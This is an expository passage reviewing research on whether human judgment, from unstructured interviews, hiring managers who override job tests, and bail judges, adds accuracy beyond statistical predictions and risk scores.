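
Some interviewees worried beforehand that the conversation would break down, but it never did. Participants in the random group agreed slightly more than the others that they could infer a lot about the interviewee and that the interview had given them valuable information. Their predictions correlated 0.42 with the actual grades, compared with 0.29 in the natural group and 0.20 in the accurate group. All of these differences between groups could be due to chance.

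The first ten minutes of these random interviews were truthful, which might have been enough for viewers to form an impression, so the interviewees in the second experiment followed the rule throughout. Viewers again rated the random interviews as highly as the truthful ones. The experimenters then told viewers that half the recordings were random and asked them to guess which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 13 guessed correctly, compared with 29 of the 32 who had watched a truthful one. Viewers did better than chance overall, but most guessed that the interview was truthful.

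Dana and colleagues then described the first experiment to 169 other students, but described the random interviews as random throughout. They asked the students which kind of interview they would want for predicting as accurately as possible. Ninety-six students (57%) ranked a random interview above no interview, and 56% ranked no interview last.

This preference has some justification. Random answers remove the information in what the student says, but the interviewer can still observe the student's face, voice and manner. Someone who weighs every cue correctly can't do worse on average for having seen them. The mistake is expecting to use those cues well, since participants in the first experiment did best without an interview.

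### Coherent stories and diluted facts

Dana and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first, which they call sensemaking, is that people can build a coherent story about someone from almost anything. They describe a woman who arrived for a job interview believing she was five minutes early, when the panel believed she was 25 minutes late. She got the job, and one of the interviewers later praised how composed she had been after arriving so late. Nobody on the panel had asked a question that would have revealed the misunderstanding, and they could just as easily have decided she was arrogant.

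In an unstructured interview, the interviewer controls the questions. If an answer doesn't fit the impression so far, the interviewer can revise the impression or ask follow-up questions until the answers fit. Either way, the interviewer feels they understand the person. But viewers who couldn't ask anything were also satisfied with random answers, so control over the questions can't fully explain this feeling.

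The second mechanism is dilution, in which irrelevant information makes people rely less on relevant information. Suppose a student has a prior GPA of 3.8, and you predict that her next GPA will be 3.7. You then learn that she has two brothers and likes hiking. Neither fact bears on her grades, but she now seems less like a typical top student, so you lower your prediction to 3.5. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) demonstrated this kind of effect using material that included snippets from interviews.

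In the notation used earlier, a made-up story adds noise to the residual, e, while dilution changes g(x), the way the interviewer uses the record. A statistical copy of the interviewer would therefore reproduce the dilution, because its weights are fitted to predictions made after an interview. To detect dilution, researchers need predictions that people made from the record without an interview.

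The experiments don't separate the two mechanisms cleanly. Without an interview, participants in the first experiment predicted almost as accurately as prior GPA alone did, which suggests that they stayed close to it. After an interview they moved further from it, which could be because they trusted it less or because they reacted strongly to the person. Dana and colleagues don't report how closely the predictions without an interview followed prior GPA, and even that figure wouldn't fully distinguish the two mechanisms.

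Dana and colleagues also point out a gap in Meehl's argument that people who were good at spotting broken legs would beat formulas overall. The argument assumes that all errors are equally bad. A medical school that badly wants to avoid admitting one dangerous student might accept many small errors about everyone else. Dana and colleagues doubt that interviewers can find such students without raising many false alarms, though an experiment on GPAs can't test that.

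### Managers who overrode a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied real hiring decisions at 15 firms that had started to use a job test. The jobs were low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call center work. For the test, applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behavior at work, and an algorithm rated them green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating, had their own information from interviews and résumés, and could hire whomever they preferred.

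In the 2017 revision of the working paper, Hoffman and colleagues report on about 266,000 hires, roughly a third of them made after testing began. The period with testing includes 400,000 applicants and 445 managers. They judged hires mainly by how long the person stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days. The firms paid for training that often took several weeks, so workers who left quickly were expensive.

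The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times. Hoffman and colleagues compared workers hired with and without testing, adjusting for location, hiring date and other factors, and found that testing increased the time people stayed in the job by about 25%. The test evidently provided useful information, and at least some managers acted on it.

Next they measured how often each manager overrode it. They counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse color and rejected the one with the better color. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Two greens are rejected, so hiring the yellow makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so this manager's exception rate is two sixths, or 33%. They divided by the maximum so that a manager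 wouldn't have a higher rate just because of the mix of applicants or the number of jobs. The average rate was 22%.

Hoffman and colleagues checked whether people stayed longer or left sooner when the manager who hired them had overridden the test more often. If managers overrode it only when they knew something better, those with stronger private information would make more exceptions and better hires, because each exception would bring in someone the test had underrated. But managers who misread applicants, or who favor people for reasons unrelated to the job, also make more exceptions, and their hires should be worse.

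At the same location and with similar applicants, workers stayed about 6% less time for each standard deviation increase in the manager's exception rate. Testing also helped less at locations where managers often overrode it. It increased tenure by 0.23 log points at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 0.09 at one a standard deviation above the average.

Some apparent exceptions weren't the manager's choice. The data don't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would seem to have ignored the test. When Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely, the result held.

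They also partly addressed the selective labels problem by finding applicants whom a manager had passed over one month but who started work in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 4% longer than the yellows whom managers had hired ahead of them, though this estimate is too noisy to mean much alone. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. However, the applicants hired later may have been the best of those whom managers had passed over, which would make the exceptions, the yellows and reds hired first, look worse than they were.

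Managers might also have been looking for fast workers, even if those workers left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues checked this using output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, so this explanation is unlikely.

The study can't distinguish favoritism toward people who share a manager's hobbies from an honest belief that the hobby is a sign of reliability. It also doesn't show that managers had no useful private information, since a manager could be right about some exceptions and wrong about more of them. In an earlier draft, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers made exceptions because they were biased, "not because they are better informed". In the later version, they claim only that bias or error is often part of the reason, which fits the evidence better.

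The comparison is also between managers who made more exceptions and managers who made fewer, so it doesn't prove that a firm should ban exceptions. The jobs were simple, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that private judgment may be more useful in skilled work. They cite Li and Agha (2015), who found that reviewers of scientific proposals contributed valuable information missing from CVs and other quantitative measures.

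### Turning the impression into a score

Interviews can predict job performance, especially when every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) summarize a 1994 meta-analysis by McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues. The figures are estimated correlations after statistical corrections, so they aren't directly comparable with the raw correlations in the GPA experiments.

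| What the interview predicted | Structured interviews | Unstructured interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Performance in training | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Structured interviews predicted job performance better than unstructured ones did, but they were no better at predicting performance in training. Oh and colleagues add that some researchers had begun to question whether structured interviews are superior.

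Even the unstructured interviews in this table did much better than chance. This is consistent with the GPA experiments, because a positive correlation doesn't show that the interview improved anyone's predictions. Participants in the first GPA experiment also achieved a correlation of 0.31 after their interviews. A researcher who had measured nothing else might have recommended interviewing, but much of that accuracy could have come from knowing the interviewees' prior GPA. To show that an interview adds accuracy, whether or not it is structured, a researcher has to compare predictions that use the interview score with predictions from the other information alone.

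A structured interview makes that comparison much easier because it turns the interviewer's impression into a number. An employer can check whether the number predicted past hires' performance after adjusting for test scores, and can then give it a fixed weight in a formula, as in the study of shock therapy patients.

Interviewers who record a number also need to mean the same thing by it. *Validity of Interviews for Admissions Evaluation* warns that ratings become unreliable when interviewers can choose for themselves which qualities matter. The admissions committee at Cornell's veterinary college worried that it would be difficult to train many interviewers and keep their interviews similar, and in 1988 it decided to stop using interviews.

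Agreement between interviewers can also be misleading. McDaniel and colleagues note that an earlier reviewer, Mayfield, had judged interviews satisfactorily reliable from ratings by people in the same interview. Those people heard the same answers and saw the same nervous start, so they might agree about an applicant whom two interviewers would rate quite differently in separate interviews on different days. Ratings from separate interviews give a better idea of how much the score depends on the applicant and how much on the occasion.

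The weight given to the interview also matters. *Examining interviewer bias in medical school admissions* reports that Hannover Medical School in Germany ranked applicants by a total in which the interview grade counted for 49% and the school-leaving grade for 51%. The law required school grades to count for more than anything else. But the medical school invited only applicants with good or very good grades, so their grades probably differed much less than their interview scores. If so, the interview decided most of the ranking, even though it counted for less than half of the total.

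## New York City bail judges and the unrecorded part of their decisions

Bail judges, unlike Goldberg's clinicians, see the people they decide about. Kleinberg and colleagues built a statistical model to imitate the decisions of New York City's bail judges using only the recorded facts, then compared its output with the judges' own decisions. The judges could also react to anything they noticed in the courtroom.

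The study appeared as a working paper in 2017 and in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. The detailed figures below come from the working paper. In its abstract, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that releasing people in order of predicted risk could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. The figure in the 2018 abstract is 24.7%.

### A model of who misses court

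The data cover arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges had to decide whether to release the defendant in 758,027 cases. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside 203,338 of these for the final version of the paper, used most of the rest to build their models, and tested the models on the remaining 110,938. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of failure to appear, so the main model predicts that outcome.

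A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of questions, such as whether they have missed a court date before, and gives everyone in the same group the same predicted risk. The model adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It uses the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. It was trained only on released defendants, though it can predict risk for any defendant.

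The model's accuracy is moderate. If you pick one released defendant who missed court and one who didn't, the model gives the first a higher risk about 71% of the time. That figure is little evidence of whether the model could improve on the judges' decisions, because that also depends on how well the judges already assess risk. The same model could help a judge who released people at random, but not one who already ranked defendants perfectly.

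The judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions for high-risk defendants. The model predicted an average 62.6% risk of failing to appear for the riskiest 1%, but judges released nearly half of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. So the judges had not identified a safe group that the model had wrongly rated as risky. However, they may have jailed the riskiest people in this group, which the model couldn't detect because it was trained only on released defendants. The judges may also have known the risks and still preferred to avoid jailing these defendants.

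### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction, the method of only ever jailing more people, to find out whether judges ranked defendants badly or just set a high limit. It works like this:

1. Group the hearings by place and time, for example all the Mondays in February 2009 at one Brooklyn courthouse. Keep the 577 groups in which at least five judges heard cases. In these groups, lenient and strict judges had defendants with similar records.
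2. Within each group, sort the cases into fifths by how lenient the judge was. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.
3. Take the people whom the most lenient fifth released and rank them by some measure, such as the model's predicted risk.
4. Hypothetically jail people from the top of that ranking until the release rate has fallen by 6.6 points. Count how many of those still free missed court.
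5. Compare this number with the number who missed court among those released by the next fifth of judges, for the same number of cases.

If judges ranked defendants' risk the same way and differed only in how much risk they accepted, stricter judges would jail the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have found all their extra detainees among the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third came from that group.

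The stricter judges detained an extra 6.6 people per 100 defendants, which prevented 9.9% of missed court dates. Jailing people by predicted risk would have prevented 20.1% with the same number of detentions, or the same 9.9% with only 2.8 extra detentions per 100 defendants. We would expect a larger reduction from the stricter judges' detentions if the judges had noticed something in court that made these people riskier than predicted from their records.

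The stricter judges' 6.6 extra detainees are about 8% of the 82.9 people whom the lenient judges released, so jailing that many at random would have prevented about 8% of missed court dates. The stricter judges did only slightly better. Their extra detainees must have been about 1.2 times as likely to miss court as the average person whom the lenient judges released. The people the model chose to jail were about 2.5 times as likely.

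### A model of the judges

The comparison so far doesn't distinguish between two possible mistakes. Judges may give the wrong weights to the facts in the record, or things outside the record may mislead them. To separate the two, Kleinberg and colleagues used the predicted judge, their model of judges' release decisions. They trained it on the same recorded facts as the risk model, but not on whether defendants returned to court.

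They then repeated the contraction with the new ranking. They started again with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges released, and first jailed those with the kind of record for which judges usually jail people.

| Judges | Extra detentions per 100 defendants | Reduction in missed court dates | Extra detentions the predicted judge needs for the same reduction | Extra detentions the risk model needs |
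|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Second strictest fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 16.6 | 11.2 |

The predicted judge did better than the actual judges at every level of strictness. With the full 6.6 extra detentions, it would have prevented 13.4% of missed court dates, compared with 9.9% for the actual judges. The people it chose to detain were about 1.7 times as likely to miss court as the average person released by the lenient judges.

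This advantage can't come from knowing more about who misses court, because the predicted judge is based only on the judges' own habits. If judges tend to give old convictions too little weight, so does the model. The model leaves out the residual, which is whatever made a judge treat one defendant differently from others with the same record. If those departures had mostly identified people who were riskier or safer than their records suggested, removing the departures would have led to more missed court dates. It led to fewer, so on average the departures made the judges' choices worse. In terms of the one-half condition, they added more error than they removed, although this test measures the order in which people go to jail, not squared error.

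The results also give a rough idea of how many extra detentions each mistake causes. For the second most lenient fifth, removing the residual reduces the detentions needed from 6.6 to 4.7, and weighting the record by actual outcomes reduces them further, to 2.8. So the way judges weighted the recorded facts added about as many detentions as everything else that influenced them. The judges were fairly consistent about defendants with low predicted risk, but they often treated high-risk defendants with certain kinds of record as if they were low risk.

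In data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, Kleinberg and colleagues again found that the predicted judge achieved better outcomes than the actual judges. Those data don't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't compare lenient judges with strict ones, and this result depends more on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

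The New York test starts with people whom the lenient judges had already released, so it also can't show how well those judges chose the 17 in every 100 they jailed. Some of those defendants might have said openly that they wouldn't come back. Private information could help judges in such cases and still do harm in doubtful cases, where lenient and strict judges disagree.

### What could be in the residual

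The test shows that the residual as a whole did more harm than good, but the residual could still contain some signal. The test therefore doesn't establish Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion in the working paper that "the unobservables create noise, not signal."

Suppose 200 defendants come before a judge who can jail only 90. Based on their records, half have a 30% risk of missing court and half have a 20% risk. In each group, half the people seem nervous and are actually 3 points riskier than their records imply, while the other half seem calm and are 3 points less risky. The judge instead adds 10 points for nervousness and subtracts 10 for calm. She estimates a 40% risk for nervous people with the worse record and 30% for nervous people with the better one, but only 20% for calm people with the worse record. She therefore jails all 50 nervous people with the worse record and 40 of the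 nervous people with the better one.

| How the judge chooses 90 people | Missed court dates prevented |
|---|---|
| Record and manner, correctly weighted | 27.3 |
| Record only | 27.0 |
| Record and manner, with a 10-point reaction to manner | 25.7 |
| Record and mood, with a 10-point effect of mood | 23.0 |

This judge jails 50% of people with the worse record and 40% of those with the better one, so a predicted judge would rank people with the worse record first. It would jail 90 people from that group, preventing 27 missed court dates. It would therefore do better than the judge, even though she was right that nervous people were riskier.

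In the last row, manner is unrelated to risk, and the judge is harsher in some hearings than in others. The predicted judge outperforms her here too, so a researcher who saw only that result couldn't tell whether her harshness was an overreaction to a real sign of risk or was unrelated to risk.

The New York data don't record demeanor, so the study can't show whether judges reacted to it or whether it predicted anything. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest mood and appearance as possible influences. The residual would also include judges' reactions to the details of lesser charges. In the 2017 abstract, Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that judges appear to respond to noise as if it were signal, but they left this claim out of the journal version's abstract.

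Money is another possible source of differences between a judge's decisions and the predicted judge's. The study counts defendants as jailed if they couldn't pay bail, even if a relative just couldn't raise the money that afternoon. Such a case would appear as a departure from the judge's usual practice, although it reveals nothing about what the judge thought of the defendant.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether judges were misjudging what people could pay by looking at defendants released without having to put up any money. Of the riskiest 1% in this group, 59.2% failed to appear, so judges were releasing very risky people even when money played no part. This is good evidence that judges misjudged risk, but it doesn't show how much of the residual came from money, because the check used the risk model and not the predicted judge.

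### Many judges averaged together

The predicted judge is a model trained on the decisions of many judges, and averaging can improve accuracy by itself, as it did for Goldberg's 29 clinicians. An individual judge might use what she sees in court well and still be less accurate than the model. The model's residual also includes differences in how judges weigh the record. If one judge gives drug charges more weight than others do, this looks like a departure from the usual practice even if she applies the same rule every day.

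Kleinberg and colleagues built separate models of individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and they show results for the seven with the most cases. Each model learned from one judge's decisions. They then used each model to choose whom else to jail among the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges. All seven models did better than the actual stricter judges.

So averaging across judges can't be the whole explanation. But the test compared each judge's copy with groups of stricter judges rather than with the judge herself, so a judge whose copy did well might also have done better than those groups.

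### Lenient judges with special insight

Contraction could credit the ranking with insight that belonged to the lenient judges. To check for this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then used it to predict how often people released by stricter judges would miss court dates. If the lenient judges had special insight, the people they released would be safer than others with the same records, so the model would predict too few missed court dates among the stricter judges' defendants. Its predictions were close to what happened at all levels of risk.

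This result also bears on the stricter judges' private information. They jailed more people at every level of predicted risk. If they had used good private information to choose whom to jail, the people they still released should have been safer than their records suggested, and the model should have predicted too many missed court dates for them, but it didn't. The more lenient and stricter judges could both have had useful private information whose effects cancelled out, but that would be an unlikely coincidence in all four of the stricter groups.

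Another test compares each judge with herself, since the same judge often releases a larger share of defendants at some times and places than at others. Kleinberg and colleagues reasoned that if judges made good use of unrecorded facts, then when a judge's release rate was high, the people she released should miss court less often than their records predicted. The estimated relationship was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.012. When a judge's release rate was 10 percentage points above her usual rate, the people she released missed court about 0.12 percentage points more often than their records predicted, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

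Whether failures should rise or fall depends on why the judge released more people. If the defendants that month were safer in ways she could see, failures should fall. If she was only more lenient, she would have to release people she had doubts about, and failures should rise if those doubts were accurate. Because these effects could offset each other, the estimate rules out a large net effect but is weaker evidence about private information than its small standard error suggests.

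### Gang tattoos and the worst case

If the risk model made all the decisions, it would release some people whom judges jailed. Those people may have had gang tattoos or other unrecorded warning signs that made them riskier than their records suggest. If they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts, the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail about 42% fewer people while keeping missed court dates at the same level.

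Kleinberg and colleagues then tried assumptions less favorable to the model. Suppose that among 100 people with a predicted risk of 40%, the most lenient judges release 70. The outcomes of those 70 are known and match the predictions. If the model would release 90, there is no direct evidence about the other 20. The researchers multiplied the predicted risk of these extra people by 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3, then assumed that all of them would miss court. This last assumption implies that the lenient judges never jailed anyone who would have returned to court.

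| Assumed risk of the extra people | Reduction in missed court dates, same number jailed | Reduction in people jailed, same number of missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 times as high | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| Twice as high | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Three times as high | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| All miss court | 14.4% | 18.5% |

The last row is doubtful. In the working paper's worst case, missed court dates would equal 10.49% of all defendants, compared with 11.34% under the judges' own decisions. That is a reduction of 7.5%, not 14.4%. Similarly, following the model would mean jailing 23.4% of defendants, compared with the judges' 26.4%, a reduction of about 11%. The other rows match the underlying rates much more closely. The model improves on the judges by either set of figures, but its worst-case margin is much smaller using the underlying rates.

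Most of the estimated gain comes from jailing high-risk people whose outcomes are known because judges had released them. Unrecorded traits such as tattoos would be a much bigger problem if the model's advantage had come mainly from releasing people whom judges had jailed.

Tattoos don't undermine the test of the predicted judge in the same way, because that test doesn't involve releasing anyone. If a judge could see a tattoo that strongly predicted missed court dates, and gave it a sensible weight, she should have done better than the predicted judge, which lacked that information. She may still have used the tattoo well but lost more accuracy through her other reactions than she gained from it.

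### Judges who wanted something else

A judge can also depart from her usual practice on purpose, like the judge in the earlier example who accepted more risk from single parents of small children. If the data don't record her reason, this leniency becomes part of the residual, and the predicted-judge test can't distinguish it from a mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues examined several other aims that judges might have, mostly by checking whether the risk model still did better than the judges once those aims were taken into account. One possible aim was preventing new crimes. The model trained on missed court dates would also have reduced arrests for new crimes by 11.1%, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those three crimes would have reduced arrests for them by 57.3% and still done slightly better than the judges on missed court dates.

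Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model would have jailed. When the researchers required the model to jail no more Black or Hispanic people than the judges had, it would still have reduced missed court dates by 24.6%. When they required equal release rates for all racial groups, the reduction was still 23.0%.

Crowded jails might have forced judges to release risky people at certain times, so the researchers made the model match the judges' release rate in each borough and each three-month period. The gains hardly changed. But this check would not detect crowding that lasted only a few days.

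Jobs and family circumstances are harder to rule out as reasons for the judges' decisions because the data don't include them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 Philadelphia experiment in which researchers gave eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those eight judges' decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing risk against family circumstances as they wanted would have ignored the guidelines. But judges may also follow official advice because it protects them from blame if a defendant does something terrible. The experiment makes it less likely that a hidden aim fully explains the residual, but it doesn't show how much of the residual was deliberate.

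### Mistakes that no private information can excuse

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that researchers who know neither a judge's aims nor what she saw in court can't prove that her decisions were mistaken without further assumptions. Any set of decisions could be correct for a judge whose aims vary enough from one kind of defendant to another. The same decisions could also be correct for a judge with good enough private information, if the missing outcomes could take any value.

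Two assumptions make a test possible. The first is that some facts in the record affect only the judge's estimate of risk, not how much risk she will accept. For example, she might accept different levels of risk for defendants of different races, but past missed court dates matter to her only as a sign of future ones. The second is that the rota gives judges similar caseloads, which limits how risky the jailed defendants could have been.

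Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 100 defendants of the same race with the same short record. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. If all 10 she jailed would also have missed court, the total would be 28, so that is the maximum. The strict judge releases 60, and 12 of them miss court. Therefore, at most 16 (28 minus 12) of the 40 people the strict judge jailed would have missed court, or 40%.

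Suppose the strict judge also releases people of the same race with much longer records, and half of them miss court. If she were using accurate information, everyone she released would have had a risk below her limit and everyone she jailed would have had a risk above it. Her limit would then have to be above 50%, the average risk of the people she released with long records, and below 40%, the highest possible average risk of the people she jailed with short records. That is impossible, so she ranked some of these defendants wrongly, whatever she saw in court and however much she cared about keeping people out of jail.

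Rambachan applied this kind of test to individual judges in New York City, using data from 2008 to 2013. He estimates that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. The true share could be higher, because a judge can make many mistakes that the test can't prove. The judges acted as if people with high-risk and low-risk records differed less than they really did.

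A judge could give that impression by paying too little attention to the record, or by letting strong reactions to people's manner outweigh it. Rambachan's method can't distinguish between these psychological causes. It shows that good private information can't explain all of these judges' decisions, but it doesn't show whether their private information made them less accurate.

Rambachan also points out that comparing the combined decisions of all judges with a model, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, requires stronger assumptions. Judges must all have the same aims and the same kind of private information, and their aims must not vary with the defendant's characteristics. Modeling judges individually relaxes these assumptions only partly, because the models are still compared with groups of other judges.

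He is also more cautious in estimating what would happen if an algorithm took over. He scores each policy by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, assuming the worst about outcomes that nobody observed. For judges who had made provable mistakes at the extremes of predicted risk, letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases did at least as well as the judges and improved the score by up to 20%. Letting it decide all of those judges' cases had mixed results and, with some weights, made the score up to 25% worse. That could mean the judges knew something useful about defendants in the middle of the range, but assuming the worst about unobserved outcomes also worsens the score of any policy that releases people whom judges had jailed.

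## Bail judges who could overrule a risk score

The New York City judges never saw Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which the researchers built afterwards from court records. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who saw a risk score and could overrule it. Their study came out as a working paper in 2023 and in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The main results in the journal abstract are the same as in the working paper, which is the source of the detailed figures below.

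The study covers 37,855 first bail hearings before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's pretrial agency gives defendants points for facts such as their age, prior arrests and pending charges. It turns the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing court. The agency recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for new arrests, about 16% of the total, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

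Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They jailed 12% of the people recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention. Some of the 12% may not have been deliberate overrides, because the study counts people who didn't pay their bail as jailed.

These judges had little chance to react to a defendant's manner. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Most of what the judges knew beyond the score came from written facts, such as homelessness or the details of the charge, and from a pretrial officer's notes. In about 8% of cases the officer recommended overriding the score, nearly always to jail the defendant. The study is therefore a good test of whether judges use unscored facts well, but it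 provides little evidence about whether impressions help.

### Comparing judges at their own release rates

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the risk score at the same release rate. They subtract the score's misconduct rate from the judge's, so a positive difference means the judge did worse.

Suppose 100 defendants come to court and 84 have a release recommendation. One judge wants to be stricter, so she releases only the 70 with the lowest scores. She has overridden 14 recommendations, but her difference is zero because she followed the score's ranking. A second judge also releases 70, but she jails ten of those low scorers and releases ten people with higher scores instead. Two of the ten she released commit misconduct, and three of the ten she jailed would have done so. That is one fewer case among the 70 people released, so her misconduct rate is 1.4 percentage points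 below the score's.

Only swaps like these affect a judge's result, but she can make them without private information. She might release someone with a high score because she thinks the score gives old arrests too much weight. A separate test has to distinguish swaps based on private information from swaps based on weighing the same facts differently.

### Estimating the risk of people in jail

To allow for the missing outcomes of low scorers whom judges jailed, Angelova and colleagues extrapolate from the differences between judges:

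1. Choose a cutoff, for example the highest score that still brings a release recommendation. About 84.5% of defendants are at or below it. Set the rest aside.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of this group she released and what share of those released committed misconduct. Adjust both for the time and shift, because the rota gives judges similar caseloads only within the same kind of shift.
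3. Plot the 62 judges on a graph, with release rates along the bottom and misconduct rates up the side. Fit a straight line, giving more weight to judges whose misconduct rates are more precise.
4. Read off the line's height at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate of the group's average risk.
5. Repeat this for other cutoffs and join up the results.

The estimated misconduct rate is 11.5% if the cutoff releases 69.4% of defendants, 13.0% if it releases 79.9%, and 14.7% if everyone is released. So a judge who released 80% of her defendants and had a misconduct rate of 16% would have done about 3 percentage points worse than the score.

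This method assumes that the line stays straight all the way to 100%, but not that judges are equally skilled. The assumption is fairly safe for groups with low scores, because many judges released nearly everyone in them. It is riskier for the whole caseload, where judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to just over 95%.

### How the judges did

| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
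| Judges who did worse than the score | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 14.1 |
| Average effect of judges' discretion on the misconduct rate | +2.4 points | 0.5 |

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is. The true figure usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the average effect is clear. At the same release rates, following the score would have prevented about 300 offenses a year.

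The other 10% of judges, or about six people, did better than the score, but no one can say with confidence which six. In the raw figures, 24% did better. Some of them had few cases and could have been lucky, so Angelova and colleagues corrected for chance. They assumed that the true differences between judges follow a bell curve, which pulls noisy results towards the average judge, who does worse than the score. Given the standard error, the share who did better could be anything from almost none to about a fifth. The evidence that most judges did worse than the score is stronger than the evidence that a few did better.

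The differences between judges reflected more than luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Each additional point by which a judge appeared to do worse than the score in the earlier half predicted that she would do 0.69 points worse in the later half (standard error 0.27).

The comparison with random release needs more caution, because the estimated share of judges who did worse than random changes a lot with the method and the outcome measured. Releasing defendants by lottery would produce an average misconduct rate of 14.7% at any release rate, since those released would be a representative sample of all defendants. A judge does worse than that only if the people she releases are riskier on average than the people she jails.

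| Version of the analysis | Worse than the score | Worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| A flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants charged with felonies | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants charged with lesser offenses | 81% | 80% |

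The estimated average risk of 14.7% for all defendants could also be too low. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or 13.2 cases. If the average risk for all 100 was 14.7%, the 17 people in jail would have added only 1.5 cases if released, a risk of about 9%. But about seven of those 17 had a detention recommendation, and 29% of released people with that recommendation committed misconduct. If the seven were equally risky, they alone would have added about two cases. Either judges mostly jailed the safer people among the high scorers, or the estimate is somewhat low. If the average risk was 16.7%, two standard errors higher, the typical judge would have done better than random release.

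An error of this kind would also make the score look too good, but it probably matters less there, because the cutoffs with lower release rates need less extrapolation. Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, then assumed the best or the worst about everyone that judge had jailed. Between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the score.

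### Judges with other aims

The checks on different kinds of misconduct make it unlikely that judges' priorities generally explain why they did worse than the risk score. A judge who cares most about violence might accept more missed court dates and look unskilled as a result. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each offense by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the score.

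The less accurate judges don't seem to have done poorly because they were trying to treat racial groups more equally. Among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, about a third of judges had a smaller gap between white and non-white release rates than the score would have produced. Judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be among the more accurate ones. At least 74% of judges did worse than the score in every group the researchers examined by race, age, education or charge.

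Judges can have aims that court records don't show. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of risk scores in release decisions. A judge who overrides a score because she thinks the public would see it as unfair may not be predicting what the defendant will do.

### What separates the better judges

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. They put a judge in the low-skill group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the score was at least 90%, so a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse counts as high-skill. If only about six judges really beat the score, most of the high-skill group did not beat it.

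The high-skill judges also had fewer cases, about 420 each on average compared with about 700 for the other group. A misconduct rate calculated from fewer cases depends more on luck, so some of these judges probably belong in the other group.

High-skill and low-skill judges used the record in much the same way. They released people at nearly the same rate at every risk score. Among people with the same score, high-skill judges were 13 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole, and low-skill judges were 15 percentage points less likely. None of the 12 recorded facts the researchers compared had a clearly different effect in the two groups.

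They then built a predicted judge for each group from the recorded facts, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. This let them split each group's performance into the part that came from using the record and the rest.

| Difference in misconduct rate from the score | All judges | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +2.4 points | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |
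| From the use of the record | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Remainder | +1.9 | −1.7 | +2.8 |

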